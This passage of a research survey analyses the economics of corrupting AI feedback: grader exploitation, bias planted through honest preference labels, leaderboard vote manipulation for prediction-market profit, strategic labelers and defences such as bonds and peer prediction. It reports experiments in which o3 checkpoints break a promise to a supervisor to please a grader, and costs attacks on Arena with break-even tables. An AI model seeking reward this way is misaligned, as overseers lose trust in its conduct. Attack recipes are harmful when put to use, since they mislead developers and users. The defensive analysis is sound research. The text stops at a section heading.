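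A more accurate grader isn't necessarily harder to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models on the verdicts of two kinds of grader. Graders that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on a fixed test than graders that answered directly, but produced the worse writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning grader, a separate reference model's rating of the writer peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The matching writer trained with a direct grader peaked at 961.

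The reference model was trained on Reddit votes and answers directly, so it might favor writers trained by graders of the same kind. A limited follow-up with another reference model was inconclusive. The fall from 803 to 501 doesn't depend on that comparison, and a test on fixed examples would not have predicted it.

### Learning what graders want

A model that learns one grader's weakness may have to find a new one when the grader changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies a more general habit, *reward-seeking*, in which a model's behavior depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because reward-seeking and obedient models then behave the same way.

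To separate the two, the researchers put them in conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish only by using it.

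They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 24% when the documents described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In log-odds, the units of a Bradley–Terry score, the gap between the two rates grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

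The late version might have learned the documents better. To check, the researchers used harmless preferences about coding style and set other pairs of authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The gaps between these pairs changed little during training, while gaps involving the grader grew. That growth was clear on some coding tests, but the results were mixed on others.

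Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. It raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in another open model, Kimi K2.5.

If this tendency carries over to new graders, replacing or patching a grader protects a developer less, because the model needs less new optimization to adapt. Højmark's team didn't measure how much less.

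### Honest labels that teach a bias

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that a bias can spread through training even when every label is honest. If the better answers from the model being trained also happen to promote a brand, judges will choose them for their quality, and the labels will favor the brand too.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to respond to prompts containing a common phrase with either a good answer that used the word "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the chosen answer contained the word, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human judges' rankings showed the same pattern. Training on these labels with either RLHF or DPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

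Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, shows how little optimization this takes. In a version of the experiment without the trigger phrase, 45.4% of answers carried the bias. The chosen answer was biased 65.0% of the time when there were two answers to choose from, 81.6% with four and 97.2% with 16. If biased answers always scored higher, the probability would be 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, where b is the share of answers that carry the bias. This formula, which is not from the study, predicts 70% for two answers and 91% for four.

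Replacing the grader didn't help. Four outside reward models favored answers without the word when quality was equal, but they still amplified the bias because they scored the better answers higher. The effect disappeared when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. In a separate test, a reward model learned the bias when only 5% of its training pairs linked the word to the better answer.

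The manipulation cost here would be zero if we counted only false labels. The attacker's effort goes into creating the link between quality and bias in the starting model, which took two rounds of fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model. It is not yet known whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter.

Defending against the bias reduces the quality gained from training. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, but the models trained with them beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third reward model, the bias reached 100% of answers, and the trained model beat the starting model more than 90% of the time. Collecting new labels from the updated model and retraining the reward model suppressed most of the bias by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

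## When is corrupting a feedback signal worth its cost?

An attack on a feedback signal is worth its cost if it earns more than it costs, for example if a $440 attack wins a $10,000 bet. Blockchain designers have to protect large sums from anyone who can buy enough votes, so their standard method is to compare the least an attack can cost with the most it can earn. Researchers have estimated the minimum cost for a few AI feedback systems. The most an attack can earn is harder to estimate, partly because people bet on the results.

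### Cost of corruption and profit from corruption

The *cost of corruption* is the least an attacker must lose for an attack to succeed, counting both bribes and penalties. The *profit from corruption* is the most a successful attacker can gain, including gains made outside the system, for example by betting that the attack will lower a price. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, call a blockchain safe in this economic sense if

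cost of corruption > profit from corruption.

Older models of blockchain security assume that a fixed share of participants is dishonest, or that each participant decides alone. Comparing an attack's cost with its profit also covers an outsider who bribes many participants at once.

Deb and colleagues apply this test to blockchains such as Ethereum, where validators deposit money and vote on which transactions are valid. In June 2023, Ethereum's validators had deposited about $33 billion, and the assets on it were worth about $410 billion. If an attack needs a third of the deposits and the system then confiscates that third, the cost of corruption is about $11 billion. Ethereum can still pass the test because an attacker can't take all the assets. The attacker profits mainly from transactions that lead someone to act outside the blockchain, as when an exchange pays out cash. The exchange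 can reduce that profit by waiting longer before it pays.

Confiscation matters because it penalizes only the validators who took part in an attack. Deb and colleagues put the cost of corruption without it at close to zero. An attack would lower the value of every validator's deposit, whether or not that validator took a bribe, so the loss gives no individual validator a reason to refuse one. A data vendor's reputation offers similarly weak protection, since a lost contract hurts honest labelers as much as dishonest ones.

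To show that a system is safe, a designer needs a lower bound on the cost of corrupting its feedback and an upper bound on the profit from doing so. Most dollar figures for AI feedback are only upper bounds on the cost. They can show that a system is unsafe if the profit is clearly larger, but not that it is safe.

### Bets that nobody can count

The profit from corrupting a feedback signal may have no upper bound. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem when they designed *Augur*, a prediction market without a central operator. People who hold Augur's token, REP, report real-world outcomes, and the system pays bettors based on their reports.

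If a dispute grows large enough, Augur splits into several versions, one for each possible outcome. Holders must move their tokens into one of them, and the version that receives the most tokens determines who gets paid. An attacker can win by moving more tokens than the honest holders do. But traders should then abandon the false version, which would make the attacker's tokens worthless.

Suppose there are M tokens, honest holders move a share S of them to the true version, and a token's price falls from P to P′ in the false one. The attacker has to move slightly more than SM tokens and loses P − P′ on each. In the worst case, the attacker takes all the money in Augur's open bets, I, plus all the money in bets elsewhere that settle on Augur's results, J. The system is safe if

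I + J < (P − P′)SM,

or if S is more than half, because the attacker then can't get enough tokens.

Augur can measure I, the money in its own bets, but not J, because anyone can open a betting market elsewhere, or make a private bet, that copies Augur's result. Peterson and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain the system is safe from a profit-seeking attacker. To get a usable rule, they assume that J is at most half of I, that honest holders move at least 20% of the tokens, and that false tokens are worthless. Under these assumptions, all the tokens together must be worth at least 1.5/0.2, or 7.5, times I.

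The answer depends a lot on those assumptions. If outside bets are twice as large as Augur's own, honest holders move only 5% of the tokens, and false tokens keep 5% of their value, the multiple rises to about 63. Outside markets raise the prize for an attacker, and they can also lower the cost of an attack. They pay Augur no fees, so if they draw traders away, REP loses value and an attacker has less to lose.

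### Betting on Arena's rankings

Arena is in a worse position than Augur because all the betting on its rankings happens on other companies' sites. Voters also put down no deposit that Arena could confiscate.

In the largest of these markets, traders bet on which company or model will lead Arena's text leaderboard at the end of a month. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists their monthly trading volume from August 2025 to October 2026. Polymarket's volumes total about $202 million. They peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and were down to $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi, a rival site, adds about $12 million. Markets on other AI questions add more. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) put the volume across all AI prediction markets at about $20 million for August 2025.

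The smallest of Polymarket's monthly trading totals, $2.9 million, is about 29 times the highest estimated cost of moving a model from second to first place, which is $99,000 based on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. An attacker could collect only part of that volume, because it counts the same money each time it changes hands and most of it goes to bets that an attacker couldn't win.

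Trading volume can be misleading, as the January 2026 market shows. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* lists $29.0 million in total volume, including $14.8 million on Meituan and Mistral but only $1.7 million on Google, which won. Accrue lists $7.5 million for the Meituan contract, while Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January* lists $258,000 and 551 traders. The figures may differ because one site counts each share at its $1 payout and the other at the price paid. In another Arena market, Struct records a purchase of 1,111 shares for $1.11, which would count as $1,111 under the first method and $1.11 under the second.

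### What an attacker could win

A better estimate starts with the bet itself. An attacker who buys n shares at an average price of c dollars, and whose manipulation raises the chance of winning to p, expects to gain

n(p − c) − cost of the manipulation.

*Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by the bot-detection vendor Castle, gives the example of a campaign that raises the chance of an outcome from 20% to 70%. An attacker who buys shares in that outcome at 20 cents each expects to gain 50 cents per share. The table shows how many shares would cover three of the cost estimates for Arena. Neither Castle nor the researchers who studied Arena make this calculation.

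| Defense on Arena | Cost of the attack | Shares to break even | Price of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $440 | 880 | $176 |
| Phone-verified accounts, 10 interactions each | $13,940 | 27,880 | $5,576 |
| A new prompt for each interaction | $99,000 | 198,000 | $39,600 |

Buying that many shares would raise their price, which limits the profit. At Ibrahim and Zaki's median rate for Polymarket, $21,773 for each five-point move, the attacker should stop buying at 70 cents, after spending about $218,000. The expected profit before the cost of the manipulation is then about $164,000. In a market as shallow as their median for culture, it is about $51,000. The strictest defense would therefore deter this attacker in the culture market but not in one at the overall Polymarket median. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from small price moves to a 50-point move. Other traders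 might also notice such heavy buying.

Smaller markets offer an attacker much less money. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17 style control off* shows $64,000 of liquidity, roughly the value of the orders waiting to trade. Struct's *Best AI model on June 20?* shows 105 traders and $8,000 of volume, which is too little to cover the attack's $13,940 cost.

Whether an attack is worth its cost also depends on the size of the lead. On November 24, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,539 points, ahead of Google's Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. Kalshi's contracts name a single model, so a bettor on Argon needed to erase an 11-point lead, which takes about 317 added votes for every 10,000 battles between the two models. Polymarket's contracts name a company, so a bettor against Google needed to push another company's model past all three. Polymarket's price for Google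 implied a 97.25% chance that it would stay first.

### The ranking at noon

A false ranking only has to last until the market settles. For the December 2026 markets, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on December 31 and Polymarket checks it at noon. Arena might find and remove the false votes a day later, but the winners would already have their money.

Castle describes a case from June 2026 in which a song called "Earrings" briefly reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart, and Kalshi paid the people who had bet on it. Before the song rose, the market price had implied a chance of about 2.5%. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has shown that a bettor paid for the streams, and there is no evidence that the singer or his team did.

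Markets could settle on an average over several days, or wait until the site has finished checking for fraud. Either change would force an attacker to maintain the false ranking for longer, much as an exchange protects itself by delaying a payout. Castle also suggests limiting the size of a market to what an attack would cost. A site can limit its own bets this way but not bets on other sites, a problem Augur also faces.

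There may be cheaper ways to win than corrupting the votes. Schneier (2026) reports in *Hacking Polymarket* that gamblers used hair dryers on weather sensors and threatened a journalist whose story would settle a bet. A cost estimate that covers only false votes misses attacks like these.

### An alleged attack on Arena

At least one person has claimed to have manipulated Arena's votes to win bets. The claim appeared in an anonymous forum post that is no longer visible. In the surviving replies, one reader put the profit at $10,000 and another at $15,000 from two markets.

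Arena's response is known mainly from readers who quoted it. They reported Arena as saying that a Python script would not be enough to beat its defenses, that an attacker might not notice when Arena filtered out false votes, and that it would publish a test showing that this kind of attack fails. One reader objected that Arena had not said whether it blocked this particular attack. These accounts don't establish whether the poster won through manipulation or bet on a model that would have won anyway.

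### The disputed UMA vote

In March 2025, Polymarket bettors accused a token holder of manipulating the vote that settled a disputed bet. The bet was on whether Ukraine would agree by the end of the month to a deal giving the United States access to its rare earth minerals. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of the UMA token, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The vote left the answer at "yes", although the two governments had not reached an agreement. About $7 million had been traded on the bet.

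Reports differ on how many votes the token holder controlled. ForkLog repeated the journalist Colin Wu's claim that one person had cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the vote, through three accounts. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* (2025) identified one account with about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest voters. On Wu's figures, that account would have had about 6.5% of the vote. Even 25% is not a majority, so other people must also have voted "yes". UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack.

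The profit is also disputed. Wu said the token holder had profited, but CoinDesk found no sign that any participant had made a large gain. According to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, Polymarket said the market had resolved too soon, since nobody had confirmed a deal. But it refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure", and the "yes" result stood.

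The $7 million is a poor measure of either the attack's cost or its gain. Because the voter still owned the tokens afterward, the attack's cost was any fall in their value plus any penalty, not their purchase price. If a system treats the winning answer as the truth and penalizes only those who voted against it, a successful attacker pays no penalty. Augur's split into versions is meant to penalize even a successful attacker, by making tokens in the false version worthless even when that version wins.

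### How large a bond has to be

Another solution is to require a deposit, or *bond*, from each evaluator and confiscate it when someone proves that the evaluator lied. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems through which AI agents hire and pay one another, works out how large the bond must be. In these systems, the customer's payment stays in escrow until an evaluator approves the work, so a dishonest provider can deliver bad work and bribe the evaluator to approve it.

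An evaluator who has posted no bond risks only future income from evaluating, so a bribe of that amount is enough. The bribe needed doesn't rise with the value of the work. A labeler who expects to earn another $3,600 from a project loses no more than that by being fired, whether the labels shape a product worth $10,000 or $10 million. A newly created account has almost no expected income to lose.

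Now suppose each evaluator posts a bond b for the job. The attacker gains g if the escrow wrongly pays out. The payout requires t approvals, and each false approval has at least a probability q of costing its evaluator the bond. An evaluator who votes falsely then expects to lose at least qb and will want at least that much as a bribe. An attacker who controls some of the evaluators loses their bonds instead. Either way, a successful attack needs t false votes, so the attacker's expected profit is at most g − tqb for each success. The attack loses money if

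b > g/(tq).

If g is $10,000, a payout needs three approvals, and the system catches half of all false votes, each bond must exceed $6,667. If it catches only 5%, each bond must exceed $66,667.

Large bonds also penalize honest mistakes. Under the $6,667 bond, an honest evaluator who accidentally approves 2% of bad work would expect to lose about $67 per bad submission. Few people would accept that for a job paying $2.10 per label. Sun and colleagues note that a workable system has to compensate evaluators for such losses and still cover its own costs.

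Honest annotators often disagree about preference labels, so one unusual label doesn't prove dishonesty. If nobody can prove that a label is false, q is zero and no bond is large enough. Bonds suit tasks with checkable answers, or test items whose right label the buyer already knows.

The formula also requires an upper limit on g, which Sun and colleagues assume is the payment in escrow. An outside bet on the evaluator's verdict would violate that assumption, just as outside bets violate Augur's.

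Bonds don't help when an attacker can fool evaluators without bribing them, for example by paying to find a weakness that model graders share. An attacker who uses only one method can choose the cheaper of buying votes and causing a shared error, so raising the bond makes no further difference once buying votes costs more. If a text that fools every grader on a panel costs $230 to find, the panel is no safer with a $6,667 bond than with none.

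### Attackers who accept a loss

The test covers only attackers who want money. Deb and colleagues point out that a malicious attacker may go ahead at a loss, even when the cost of corruption exceeds the profit. If w is what the result itself is worth to the attacker, the attack is worthwhile whenever

profit + w > cost.

A political group might value a misleading fact-check at far more than the $30.50 that ten ratings on X would cost, even if it hasn't placed a bet. An AI company might value first place on a leaderboard for the customers it brings. An outsider can't measure either value.

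Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) describes a 21-year-old man who published invented polls before the 2026 US midterm elections. People suspected him of trying to move prediction markets. He called the polls a social experiment to see how quickly false figures would spread, and said he was not trying to profit from the attention. If that is true, comparing his costs with his possible winnings would not have predicted what he did.

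Deb and colleagues propose a stronger standard, under which no honest user loses money even if an attack succeeds. Users would buy insurance, and the system would compensate them with money confiscated from the attackers. This works when victims can show how much was stolen, but someone who chose a worse AI model because of a false ranking would have trouble showing how much they lost.

### Using the same accounts again

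An attacker may spread the cost of an attack over several targets. Castle warns that someone could build a pool of old accounts on popular platforms, leave them mostly idle, and activate them whenever a suitable bet appears. Schechter excluded this case when he said a $1,000 lock could protect $100.

If the pool costs F, using it on target j costs uⱼ, and success there earns gⱼ, the attacker makes money when

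g₁ + g₂ + … > F + u₁ + u₂ + ….

An attack can be unprofitable against each target alone but profitable against several together. The 4,500 phone-verified accounts in the estimate for Arena would cost $13,500 a month, so an attack that earned $6,000 there would lose money. If the attacker could use the same phone numbers that month on two other sites with equal prizes, the total earned would be $18,000, which leaves up to $4,500 for other costs. An attacker can also profit from one false ranking on both Polymarket and Kalshi without casting extra votes.

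A site can't check this inequality on its own, because it doesn't know what else an attacker could do with the accounts. It can make reuse harder by requiring something an attacker can't use twice. Sun and colleagues require a separate bond for each job, because an evaluator who put up one bond for ten jobs could lie on all ten and lose it only once. A phone number is easier to reuse, since it can verify accounts on many sites at the same time.

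## Do the cost figures hold when labelers misreport to get their way?

Strategic labelers misreport without being paid, to get the result they want, but the cost estimates so far assume that an attacker has to buy every false judgment. Suppose five people rate an answer from 1 to 10, and their honest scores are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, which average 5.6. The last person thinks 5.6 is too low and reports 10 instead of 8, which raises the average to 6.0. If the scale had no upper limit, that person could report 20 and raise the average to 8, their honest score.

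The median, or middle score, is 5 whether that person reports 8 or 10. No report can bring it closer to 8, so the person may as well be honest. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof in this example, but standard preference training is not. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes the median as a widely used way to get truthful reports, for example when a planner asks people where they live before choosing a site for a facility.

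### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on labels from people who disagree ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score. Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by misreporting under the Borda count.

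Suppose five labelers compare every pair among four answers. Three rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. One of those two falsely labels A as worse than both C and D.

| Answer | Comparisons won, all honest | Comparisons won, one labeler lying |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

B now comes first. The labeler flipped two of the 30 labels, and neither compared A with B. A developer who audited only the comparisons between the top two answers would find nothing wrong. Most of the labelers still prefer A to each of the other answers.

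Labelers may have a sympathetic reason to lie, because the Borda count barely reflects how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users have higher incomes and slightly prefer other content, so the trained chatbot offers less of this information, even though low-income students lose far more than the others gain. An honest label can't show how much a student needs the grant, but lying about other comparisons could give that student more influence.

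### What it costs to rule out lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who want to change the trained model's behavior. It finds that they can manipulate two existing methods for combining diverse preferences. One maximizes the labelers' total reward, and the other maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler.

The example for the first method has two labelers and two answers scored on two features. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second. Answer a scores 0.5 on both features, while answer b scores 0.75 on the first and zero on the second. Labeler 1 prefers answer b and pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, so answer a appears worthless to them.

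| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| True value to labeler 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to labeler 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total from honest reports | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total after labeler 1 lies | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the winner from a to b. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.50.

In the worst case, one strategic labeler can leave the group with almost none of the value it could have had, no matter how many labelers there are. This result comes from an extreme example in which the honest labelers' weak preferences add up to the most one person is allowed to report, so a single exaggerated report outweighs them all. The example wouldn't work with three or more labelers if everyone's preferences had to be equally strong.

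Strategyproof training can also give much worse results. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labelers, the worst-case result of any strategyproof method is at most 1/k of the best achievable value. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: if a voting rule can choose among three or more outcomes and nobody can gain by lying, the rule must always follow one fixed voter. That voter's favorite might be worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while another outcome is worth nearly 1 to everybody. With 100 labelers, the rule then delivers about 1% of what was possible. Choosing partly at random doesn't improve this worst case.

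### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The 1/k limit applies when labelers can have any preferences over the possible outcomes. To avoid it, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behavior independently. For example, the developer must always be able to make answers more polite without making them longer.

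Their method, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, fits separate reward weights to each labeler's data by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), the usual way to fit a reward model. Around each estimate, it defines a region of weights that fit the labels nearly as well. It then takes the median weight across labelers for each feature and chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable medians those regions allow.

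If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. The developer would turn each feature fully up if its median weight were positive and fully down if it were negative. A labeler who wants more politeness can't raise a negative median by exaggerating, because their own weight is already above it. With limited data, an estimate can land on the wrong side of zero by chance, which leaves some room to gain by misreporting. Apart from constants and logarithms, the most a labeler can gain is

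κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviors poorly. Halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons from each labeler.

The method also gives up some quality. Its shortfall from the best achievable average reward is at most about

√(d/k) + κ′k√(d/n),

where κ′ is like κ but measures only how well the data cover the best behavior. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the developer adds labelers. The second comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of labelers. To keep the second term constant with twice as many labelers, each labeler must make four times as many comparisons, so the developer needs eight times as many in total. That would raise the cost of a $21,000 dataset to $168,000. A cheaper method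 might exist, since this is only an upper bound on the shortfall.

The guarantees don't cover reward models that learn their own features. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits the gain from lying. Its method gives each group of labelers a reason to report its true first choice, but groups may still gain by misreporting their other preferences.

### Labels that show only a direction

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a case in which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. They use the word "impact" differently from economists who study markets. Here it means a list of numbers that summarizes how a deployed model's choices affect people. Suppose the model has to choose between two answers to each question. If α is the difference between the answers' features and P is the probability that the model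 picks the first one, then

impact = the average of α(P − ½) over all questions.

A person's gain compared with having a model that picks at random is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a rule is strategyproof if it settles each question by votes that show only which answer each person prefers, and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen. Under such a rule, voters can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer, and a false vote can only hurt the voter on that question.

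RLHF comes close to this. If the questions used in training resemble those the model will face, RLHF has the same effect as answering each question by picking a random labeler and copying their choice. But honest labels also reflect how strongly a labeler prefers an answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference might choose their preferred answer only 60% of the time. They can exaggerate by choosing it every time, which raises the answer's share of the labels by four percentage points if ten people label equally often. As honest labelers become more consistent, they have less room to exaggerate, and in the limit of perfect consistency RLHF becomes strategyproof.

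This result seems to conflict with the four-answer Borda example, where every honest label was perfectly consistent and lying still helped the labeler. The difference appears to come from how the developer uses the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between two answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A labeler who falsely ranks A below C then makes the model choose C over A more often, which the labeler doesn't want. In the Borda example, only the top answer matters, so false labels about C and D don't hurt the labeler. Best-of-n sampling and heavy reinforcement learning also favor the top-scoring answer, so the more a developer optimizes against the reward model, the less protection this result is likely to offer.

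Copying a random labeler can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care a lot and most people mildly prefer the opposite, as in the Pell Grant example. Wojtowicz and colleagues found limited losses in four datasets of real choices, including one in which 2,387 people compared language model answers. People in these datasets rarely had the sharply opposed preferences that cause the worst case.

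### Charging people for their influence

Payments can also make lying unprofitable. The best-known scheme is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the harm their report does to everyone else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a version for fine-tuning that combines several participants' reward models.

Suppose the values in the two-labeler example are in dollars. If labeler 1 is honest, answer a wins. Labeler 2 alone would also have chosen a, so labeler 1 pays nothing and keeps a benefit of $0.50. If labeler 1 lies, b wins and labeler 2 loses $0.50. Labeler 1 must pay that $0.50, which reduces their benefit from $0.75 to $0.25.

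The same rule charges labeler 2 $0.25 for an honest report, because that report stopped labeler 1 from getting b. Advertisers might accept such a charge, but labelers expect to be paid. A developer could pay labelers a flat fee to cover the charges, but would still have to get them to state their preferences in dollars. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

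*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) uses an auction to buy the answers that preference labels compare, not the labels themselves. Four language models each supply an answer and declare its quality. The developer buys the two answers with the highest declared quality and pays both suppliers the second-highest figure. Zhang and Duan argue that each supplier does best by declaring honestly, but this payment rule doesn't seem to guarantee it. If the declared qualities are 400, 300, 200 and 100, both winners receive 300. The supplier that declared 300 could instead declare 399 and receive 399. Paying both winners the third-highest figure would remove this incentive. The protocol also measures quality by length, so a supplier can earn more by padding an answer.

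### Paying labelers according to their peers

*Peer prediction* pays each labeler according to what other labelers report, so unlike the bonds in the previous section, it doesn't require proof that a label is false. In the original version, a report works like a bet on another labeler's report. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) explains that honesty pays best if everyone else is honest, but that there can be other patterns of reporting in which no labeler gains by deviating alone.

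Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for pairwise comparisons. Suppose a labeler prefers A to B. The developer finds two other labelers who compared a third answer, C, one against B and one against A. If the first labeler is right that A is better, C should beat B more easily than it beats A. The payment is

- +2 if C beat B and lost to A
- −2 if C lost to B and beat A
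- 0 otherwise.

If the labeler reports B instead, the signs reverse. Suppose that, given the labeler's honest opinion, C has a 60% chance of beating B and a 40% chance of beating A. An honest report then earns 0.40 on average and a lie earns −0.40. If each unit is worth $1, lying costs the labeler $0.80 per label. When everyone labels at random, the average payment is zero.

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people with similar backgrounds. More than 75% of them would have received a positive average payment for honest reports, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The payment still worked when the researchers included people with less similar backgrounds, but they warn that it may fail when opinions are highly polarized. A person whose tastes are the opposite of their peers' could earn more by lying.

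The developer also has to arrange the comparisons so that each pair can be matched with a third answer, which can take up to six times as many comparisons. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) instead proposes paying for agreement between rankings, but says that Chen and colleagues' payment is well suited to data in which each person makes few comparisons.

Chen and colleagues assume that labelers care only about their pay. A labeler who wants to distort the ranking will compare the lost payment with the value of the distortion. If 100 false labels would bring a labeler $1,000, or $10 per label, a penalty of $0.80 won't stop them. To raise the penalty above $10, each unit must be worth more than $12.50. If the developer also adds a flat $25 so that no payment is ever negative, an honest label costs about $30 on average, or 14 times the earlier estimate of $2.10.

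### Limiting influence to proven accuracy

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a defense that requires no payments, called the *influence limiter*. A recommender system predicts how much a user will like an item and updates the prediction as other people rate it. When the user rates the item, the system checks whether each earlier rating made the prediction more or less accurate. Raters whose ratings improved predictions get more influence over later ones.

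The system caps the harm from each new rating at the rater's total past benefit plus a small allowance, c/n. The designer chooses n, the number of fake accounts to guard against, and c, the total damage to tolerate. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, a new account can do only 0.001 units of damage, while a rater who has reduced the error by 0.2 can do up to 0.201 units. Together, 1,000 fake accounts can't cause more than one unit of net damage.

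New honest raters start with the same small allowance, so the system discards some of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost per honest rater grows with ln(n/c), and that any system with the same protection must lose about this much in the worst case. Guarding against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand roughly doubles the loss. Guarding against an unlimited number would mean ignoring honest raters completely.

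The limit applies to the total damage across all items, so an attacker can build up influence with accurate ratings and then use it on a single item. This could be worthwhile to someone who has bet on one day's leaderboard. The limit also covers only a rating's immediate effect, although a false rating can distort how the system interprets later ones.

To use this defense on preference labels, a developer would need trusted judgments to check labelers against. Outsiders with fake accounts would have to submit accurate labels before they had enough influence to do harm, which raises the cost of an attack. Building that influence would cost hired labelers less, because the developer pays them for those accurate labels.

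### Counting the labels an attacker gets for free

A cost estimate that assumes every labeler is honest has to change if some of them already want what the attacker wants. Suppose an attack needs K label flips at c dollars each when everyone is honest. If strategic labelers supply H flips in the attacker's favor and O flips against it, the cost becomes

c × (K + O − H), or zero if this is negative.

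For example, erasing A's 5-point lead after 10,000 comparisons took 72 flips, or about $150. Suppose 1% of the labelers always choose B. They make about 100 comparisons and would honestly have chosen A in 51, so the attacker gets 51 flips for free and has to buy only 21, for about $44. If another 1% always choose A, they add about 49 flips in the other direction, and the cost rises to about $147.

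If about 1.4% of labelers always choose B and nobody lies for A, A's lead disappears and the attacker pays nothing. Collecting more labels doesn't help if this share stays the same. With a million comparisons, an attacker facing only honest labelers would have to pay about $15,000 to flip enough labels, but the same 1.4% would still erase the lead for free. Corruption-robust training can limit the damage from strategic labels, as it does with other bad labels.

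When lying carries a penalty, a labeler who favors the briber's outcome may still want a bribe, but a smaller one than an indifferent labeler would. If the labeler expects to lose ℓ by lying and to gain v from the lie's effect on the result, they will lie for any bribe of more than ℓ − v, and for no bribe at all if v is larger than ℓ. The gain depends on how much their own labels affect the result. For example, if a labeler values the result at $1,000 but can raise its chance by only one percentage point, v is $10. If lying would cost them $15, a bribe of just over $5 is enough.

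Developers can't observe v directly, but they can estimate how much a labeler could gain under a given training rule by searching for the most profitable lie. Researchers who design auctions with neural networks run a similar search and call the largest possible gain *regret*. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a weak search can underestimate regret and make a rule look safer than it is. A developer who underestimates v this way will overestimate the bribe an attacker has to pay.

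## Do the cost figures hold when labelers collude or are bribed?

Developers can send each item to several labelers and keep the majority's answer, which protects against one careless or dishonest labeler. *Colluding labelers*, who coordinate their answers, weaken that protection. They may have made an agreement or taken the same bribe, or one person may control all their accounts. The amount by which collusion lowers the cost of an attack depends largely on whether the colluders can choose their items and whether the developer checks answers against a source the colluders don't control.

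### Capturing a majority

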